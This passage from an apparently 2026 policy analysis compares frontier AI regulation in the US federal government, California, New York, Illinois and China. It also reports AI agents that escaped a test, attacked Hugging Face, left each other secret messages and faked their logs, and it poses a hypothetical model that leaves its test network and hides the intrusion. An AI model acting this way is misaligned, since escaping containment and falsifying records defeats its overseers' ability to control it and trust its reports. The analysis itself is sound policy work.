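Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The National Law Review adds that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to check compliance and sets no standards for auditors. Companies don't have to publish the audits.

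The most detailed criticism comes from a former official who negotiated for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. When CFIUS lets a risky deal go ahead on conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official's article in Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, applies the same tests to the accord. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

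The accord's wording is slightly stronger than this suggests, since it ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which most readers would take as a promise. But replacing every "should" with "will" wouldn't help much. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring missed an agent leaving its test network. The auditor tells the board committee, which asks managers to fix the problem, but they decide to wait until after a product launch. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government, so officials might never find out. If they did, they couldn't use the accord to fine the company or delay the launch.

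Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves some questions about frontier AI unanswered. Support for this view comes from an argument in the National Law Review that technical rules for building a model can go out of date within months, whereas a duty to have working controls and let outsiders test them could last for years.

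That is a good argument for leaving technical details to companies and auditors, but it doesn't explain why the audits should be voluntary. Congress could require an audit without specifying how to train a model. The accord's signatories themselves accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act on AI without an AI statute. On 30 September, the day after the accord, an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

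The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and ask a court to compel a company that refuses. Its main law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An agent that breaks into a company and exposes its customers' data might fit this description. The unfairness test would be harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the developer has used and that has harmed no one.

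The ban on deception could give voluntary promises some legal force. The FTC could sue a developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, but it couldn't sue a developer just for not hiring an auditor. Companies can also reduce the risk of being sued by promising less, so strict enforcement might lead to vaguer safety policies.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It normally seeks an order to change the practice, and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order. The inquiry is therefore better suited to obtaining information and preventing a second incident than to preventing the first.

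### Three proposals in Congress

A statute could combine these scattered powers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from the same week, evidently this one, that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws.

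The section on frontier safety developed into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a rival bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November.

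| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Developers of models that Commerce Department rules would cover |
| What they disclose | Risk plans, reports on new models, and incidents | The model itself, with information on its training, safety tests and release plans |
| Who examines the model or the company | Licensed private organisations, for the very largest developers | The NSA |
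| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The NSA, in effect, for 30 to 60 days and until the developer follows its recommendations |
| Effect on state law | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | None reported |

The details of the FRONTIER Act's audits and its effect on states come from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The act's most important feature for frontier developers is its emergency power. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order even sooner. No current federal law gives an official that power over a model the company hasn't released.

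According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm from the Medicare intrusion was far below this high threshold. The secretary could still act on what the same model might do next, but would need evidence of imminent danger, which would have to come from the incident reports and audits. Someone would also have to read them, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office responsible.

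The American AI Security Act would instead require the NSA to review every covered model before its release, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. MeriTalk reports that the agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an overloaded agency could let a dangerous model through. The requirement also seems to apply only to models intended for release, so it would not cover a model used only internally.

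The bills could complement each other, because one provides for emergency restrictions on internal use and the other for a routine check before release. But they would put different institutions in charge. Trahan has argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency that the public can question, not in the national security services.

OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits for the largest companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI has endorsed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Anthropic went further in its June statement, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Both companies might still dispute details, such as who chooses the auditor.

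### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and will take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Any bill that hasn't passed by January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a procedure for blocking a vote, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Trump has opposed binding safety rules and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, assuming every member votes and all Democrats vote to override. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation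 In The New Congress* (2026), but co-sponsoring a bill is much easier for Republicans than voting against a president of their own party.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so California and New York could keep stricter rules for frontier developers. It would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. These changes should please Democrats but could lose Republican votes that the bill needs. AP reported on 4 December that legislators still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, or on which ideas a final bill would contain.

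Congress could learn more about the companies without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The request is not binding, but from January those leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, which could force a company to provide documents and testimony, though Congress would first need some reason to ask for them.

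### A lack of power or a lack of will

The US government appears to have the legal power to require developers to share information about frontier models, but has chosen to stop using it. It compelled reports under the Defense Production Act in 2024 and stopped because a new president revoked the executive order requiring them, which no court had struck down.

The law leaves a gap in the government's power to stop a model. Officials reportedly lacked the authority to block wider access to Mythos in the spring, and their June letter depended on a doubtful definition of "export" and on the nationality of the users. It offered no clear basis for stopping Americans from using a dangerous model or for ordering a company to pause a training run. An order with a firmer legal basis would probably need a new statute.

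But Congress could pass that statute, and its failure to do so is also a political choice. According to AP, the Republican majority of 2025 and 2026 focused mostly on supporting innovation. Trump ruled out compulsory licensing in his order and cut the proposed review period by two-thirds. The evidence therefore supports a lack of political will as the main explanation. Weak legal powers, which politicians have left in place, are a secondary one.

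But the administration has been willing to intervene. It withdrew two models worldwide and tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. It has avoided a general rule that would apply to every developer and limit its discretion. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Fable was dangerous enough to withdraw, those models should have faced the same test. If it was not that dangerous, Anthropic had no independent reviewer who could establish this before it had to switch the model off.

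## California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers

While Congress has argued over a federal statute, three states have passed their own laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in early July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire independent auditors.

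### What the companies must do

The three laws use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers must also count the operations used in post-training. If pre-training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later training took another 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

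Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
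| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

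The California and New York entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the dates, audits and penalties of the signed law, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the reporting rules. Finer details on Illinois, including its whistleblower rules, come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that predates the final text.

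A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about that danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The threshold for a catastrophe, as in the federal FRONTIER Act, is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the framework duties in New York and California identical, though New York's law is slightly more demanding because it requires the explanation "in detail".

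Companies still choose their own danger thresholds, as they did in the Seoul commitments. But the attorney general can now seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, so a published promise has some legal force. A company could still drop a promise like Anthropic's pause pledge from its framework without anyone's permission, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

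A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It can publish the summary on the day of release, which gives officials no time to read it beforehand.

**Internal use.** New York and Illinois have adopted the rule in California's SB 53 that large developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the new office has to agree to it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty tied to risk assessments can backfire unless the law also sets minimum standards for those assessments, because a company that assesses less has less to report.

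California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling officials about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees don't get this protection against punishment but can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois's engrossed bill has similar rules but lacks the burden-of-proof provision.

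**Penalties.** The fines are very small relative to the largest companies' revenue. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The limits apply to each violation, so fines for several violations could add up. A company preparing to sell shares might also fear the lawsuit more than the fine.

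The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but in California and New York the penalty for not reporting applies only to large developers. Illinois's engrossed bill has the same gap.

### An intrusion during internal testing

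Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 1 March 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force, an engineer discovers that the model has left its test network, entered the computers of a company in Chicago and copied some files.

Whether the developer has to tell anyone depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three states. There are four kinds:

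1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

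Copying the files hurt nobody, so the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident to any state. If the model also deleted log entries to hide the intrusion, the fourth category might apply. But the developer's lawyers could argue that one theft of files doesn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Now suppose the Chicago company runs a hospital's computers, the intrusion shuts them down and a patient is injured. Because this is a loss of control that caused an injury, the developer must tell Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Saturday 4 March, and California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. New York's deadline would also be Saturday morning, but its act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so an unreleased model in San Francisco might not be covered. If other patients are in imminent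 danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

None of the three acts requires the developer to warn the hospital. The report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and a note on whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still want to know, such as how secure the test network was, what instructions the model had and how hard it was to stop. New York's office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, but California's office has no such power under SB 53.

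No state agency can use these acts to order the developer to stop testing, even after the injury. New York comes closest, with a filing requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement only covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office has no stated power to reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that never files one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois's engrossed bill contains almost the same rule.

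The attorney general could still ask a judge for an order under another law, since the acts leave existing legal remedies in place. A judge might well stop a developer from repeating an intrusion that had already injured someone, but would be harder to persuade to halt a training run because of what the next model might do.

### California's first year

The example resembles OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials decided that attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

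In July, Arnold and Llerena explained why the law might not apply. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out three of the four categories. Under the fourth, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also noted that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. A materially greater risk of catastrophe was the hardest part to establish.

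The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. In late August, about two weeks after Snow's assessment, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could reasonably have reconsidered the question, though the office later repeated that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

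That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, but it seems odd for a law on catastrophic AI risk to leave out an attack by about 700 agents that their developer had failed to contain. Reports are useful mainly before anyone dies, because officials will hear about a disaster anyway. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and safeguard failures. The drawback is that a small office would have more reports to read, including many that turn out not to matter.

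Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. Mission Local's September account of SB 53 mentioned that investigation but no penalty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The New York and Illinois laws couldn't have been tested by December 2026 because neither takes effect until January 2027.

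In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it after opposition from OpenAI, several members of Congress and others. SB 53 was Wiener's compromise, and legislators weakened it further before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer objections.

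Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It might have exposed the attack sooner, but a shutdown switch only helps if someone notices that a model has escaped, and OpenAI took days to connect its agents with the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since changed its position and asked California to strengthen SB 53.

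### Private auditors

States have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Reports under California's law go to an office that also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's new office is part of a financial regulator. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, but the office will still compete with them for the same experts.

Illinois's engrossed bill would require developers to hire independent auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor whatever material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't certify that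 any model is safe, and a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could pass.

An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to relevant material, although the developer could redact parts of the audit report before giving it to the state. Even with redactions, this would be better than access that the company can limit. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study only 18 days of agent activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident.

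Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a larger role for private bodies in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise and oversee several of them. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

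Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he wants competing bodies to try different methods. These bodies would oversee companies rather than particular models, because developers change their models constantly. They could then also examine internal models and research practices, which is an advantage over the state laws, since those require the most detailed public disclosures only when a company releases a model.

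Two California measures from the 2025–26 legislative session, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with similar questions. Under SB 813's 2025 text, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Under AB 1405's 2025 text, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct.

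### Would companies choose lenient auditors?

The obvious objection to Ball's proposal is that developers would choose the body whose certificate is easiest to get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict body costs a developer $50 million a year in fees, tests and delays, and a lenient one costs $5 million. If both provide the same legal protection, the developer saves $45 million a year by choosing the lenient one.

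Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. For example, the state could close a negligent body and remove the legal protection of every developer it certified. If losing that protection would cost a developer $200 million, the developer should avoid the lenient body only if the state's yearly chance of catching the problem is above 22.5%, because 22.5% of $200 million is $45 million. The state therefore needs enough experts to recognise a bad certifier. It needs fewer than it would to inspect every developer itself, but private governance doesn't remove the shortage of experts it was proposed to address.

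There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects how truthfully they report. In a field experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported that a factory was within the legal limit when it wasn't. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

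Illinois bans paying an auditor for a good result, but it lets the developer choose its auditor and replace a strict one the next year. Assigning auditors at random would fix this, though it would be difficult while so few organisations can audit a frontier developer. It would also conflict with Ball's plan, in which developers choose among competing bodies. He could keep several bodies but have them compete for the state's approval instead of the developers' business.

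The plan's other weakness is that joining is voluntary. Protection from lawsuits is worth little to a developer that doesn't expect victims to win, so the least careful companies might stay out. The protection is at least narrow, covering only misuse by customers. No customer told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI could still have been sued over that attack.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

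The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December the president signed an order that, according to IAPP, sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York enacted the RAISE Act despite the administration's opposition to state AI laws.

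An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. The threat to withhold broadband money could be more effective, especially in a poorer state considering its first AI law.

Congress is far less likely to override state AI laws now that Democrats have won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to the National Law Review. Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Wiener will enter Congress in January and wants federal safety standards with independent checks, according to Crowell & Moring. But Trump will control the Justice Department until January 2029.

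The states have also prepared for federal rules. California and New York can let a developer follow an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois's engrossed bill allows a federal substitute only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

A developer could argue that the First Amendment protects it from having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court found that the law probably compelled companies to speak about controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument about having to explain what makes a model dangerous. California could answer that a framework describes a company's own safety procedures, as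 a factory's safety plan does. The confidential incident reports seem safer from this challenge than the published frameworks, because the reports mostly state facts to a regulator.

**Interstate trade.** Opponents can also argue that a state may not regulate the whole national industry. A developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for Californians and another for Texans, so California's choices affect people who can't vote in its elections. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the affected farms were in other states, but the court held that this alone didn't make the law unconstitutional.

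California is in a stronger position to regulate AI than it was to regulate pork, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Much of what critics describe as California governing the country is the state regulating companies based there. California didn't need those companies' consent, but their objections shaped the law. Legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold in response to opposition.

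The complaint that state laws create a confusing patchwork is also weaker for these three laws than for state AI rules in general. Their definitions are nearly the same, and a developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for an Illinois audit will meet the strictest version of most duties. The complaint would be stronger if a state could halt a model. If Illinois could order a Californian company to stop a training run, its officials would be deciding what the rest of the country could use, and voters elsewhere would have a good reason to want Congress to make that decision.

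## China, where the state has more direct means over its companies

In November 2020 Chinese regulators summoned the managers of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. If this kind of power over companies were enough to govern frontier AI, China should govern it better than the United States or the EU. China also has many models to govern, since its developers made 30 of the notable models of 2025.

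### From algorithm filing to public release

China has regulated AI one type of service at a time. The first of these rules, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content, such as those behind short-video feeds. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, explains that a provider must file its algorithm with the authorities and assess its security if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider can file up to ten working days after launch, so filing gives officials a record of the algorithm but does not let them block it before launch.

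The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, go further. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information and prevent banned content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A service that could influence public opinion again needs a security assessment and a filing. The text doesn't explicitly require approval before launch, but the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), uses the filing almost as a licence. A company sends its test results to the provincial office, which examines them and passes the case to Beijing. The company normally waits for clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public.

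A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app with the local office, which is easier than going through the national procedure.

| | Services filed nationally | Apps and features registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |
| Added in ten months | 497 | 520 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the second from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator evidently has the staff to process about 50 national filings a month, far more than the EU's AI Office could handle. But most of these services are far from the frontier, and the totals don't show how many applications the regulator rejected or how closely it reviewed those it approved.

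### What the tests measure

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company, or a testing firm it hires, writes at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and draws a sample. It also writes two smaller sets, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

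| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across the 31 risks | 1,000 | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

The last test includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

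Officials also run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was making ByteDance, Alibaba, the start-up Moonshot and others submit their models to reviews, in which officials asked batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. No American agency had a compulsory test like this at the time or has one now.

These pass marks make sense for harms that build up over many answers, such as prejudice against an ethnic group, but much less sense for weapons. If a model gave a working recipe for a nerve agent in response to one of the 300 questions it should refuse, it could still pass with a score of 99.7%.

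Officials keep considerable powers over a service after it launches. A provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. The authorities can order a company to fix a violation, or to suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

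Since September 2025, China has required providers to mark AI-generated content with both a label that people can see or hear and hidden information in the file that identifies its source. Online platforms must check for the hidden information and warn users. These labels could help someone recognise a faked video, but they don't reduce the risk from a model that can break into computers.

The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI companion apps, which imitate a human personality and offer a continuing emotional relationship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rules article by article. A provider may not offer a virtual partner or family member to anyone under 18. Every two hours, it must remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking. If a user seems suicidal, the provider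 must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The provider must assess safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial officials review the reports each year and can inspect a company on site if it skips its assessment. App stores must check the paperwork before listing an app. An order to close the service would be a much heavier penalty than the rules' own fines, which stop at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small fraction of New York's maximum for a first violation.

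The rules require companies to address a real danger to users before launch. But they exclude work assistants, question-and-answer tools and scientific research, which are the uses most likely to involve a model that writes attack code or helps design a pathogen.

### Influence outside the rules

The Chinese state also influences developers as an investor, funder and host. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund set up by the CAC had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such a stake, known as a golden share, is too small to matter financially but can come with a board seat or a say in certain decisions. In March 2025, state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments in Zhipu, the developer now called Z.AI.

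Local governments also offer subsidies. Companies in Shanghai that develop or apply AI models can claim vouchers towards renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). A company that depends on these vouchers has a reason to stay on good terms with the city, even though the city gains no ownership.

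The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for them to operate, and party rules call for one wherever at least three party members work. Their presence gives the party a channel into a developer but doesn't show that the party decides which models to train.

More direct intervention is known mostly from press reports. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. That September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced that it would examine Meta's purchase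 of Manus, an AI company founded in China that had moved to Singapore.

The label "industry" is less informative for Chinese models because it records only where a model's authors work. It doesn't capture the control an official has by being able to influence which chips Alibaba buys, for example. The state's golden share in Alibaba, though, is in a media business, not the unit that builds its Qwen models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. It would be misleading to call either company an arm of the state or to assume that either is as independent as an American start-up.

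### Dangerous capabilities, training and internal use

The 2023 rules don't apply to companies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it to write code for its successor without filing anything under them. If the model later becomes a public service, the rules cover whether its training data were lawful, accurate and diverse, but not how much computing power the company used or what the model learned to do. Zou and Zhang, who study law and journalism, describe the rules as aimed at public-facing services, particularly the safety of their content.

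China's 2024 testing standard also advises providers to pay close attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. The second version of the national AI safety framework, which the standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the spread of weapons knowledge in more detail, though it is guidance without penalties.

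The most specific Chinese work on these risks is also voluntary. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. In 2026 Z.AI helped write the framework on open-weight models described in the first section.

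A binding rule on ethics review from March 2026 applies to companies' AI research as well as their products, according to Han Kun's overview. An organisation whose work could raise ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work. Three kinds of high-risk project also need review by experts, and Latham & Watkins describes these as projects affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health. A developer could arguably train a model with strong hacking abilities without falling into any of the three groups, in which case its own committee would make the final decision.

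In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common trick for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, and it tested downloaded weights instead of the service that Chinese users get. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. DeepSeek had satisfied China's content regulator without making its model hard to misuse in this way.

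The Chinese government could argue that it doesn't need a statute to stop a dangerous model. The officials who told Alibaba which chips not to buy could presumably also tell it not to start a training run, and refusing would be risky for the company. In the United States, officials who wanted to withdraw Anthropic's Fable model had to stretch export law to do it.

This is a good argument about stopping a model, but officials first have to know that the model should be stopped. The interventions described above concerned content, chips, staff and a foreign buyer, not a model's ability to help build a weapon. The government may have acted privately on other risks, but outsiders can't check, and neither a Chinese developer nor a foreign government can plan around an unwritten rule. China's leaders also want rapid progress. A State Council plan of August 2025 calls for AI across the economy and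 supports open-source development, so the officials who can slow a developer down also have orders to help it.

### Open weights leave every government with the same problem

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Like other Chinese chatbots, R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or gave official answers. Within a month, the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer these questions and published the result. This undid controls on content, the area China regulates most strictly, and neither Beijing nor DeepSeek could recall the altered model.

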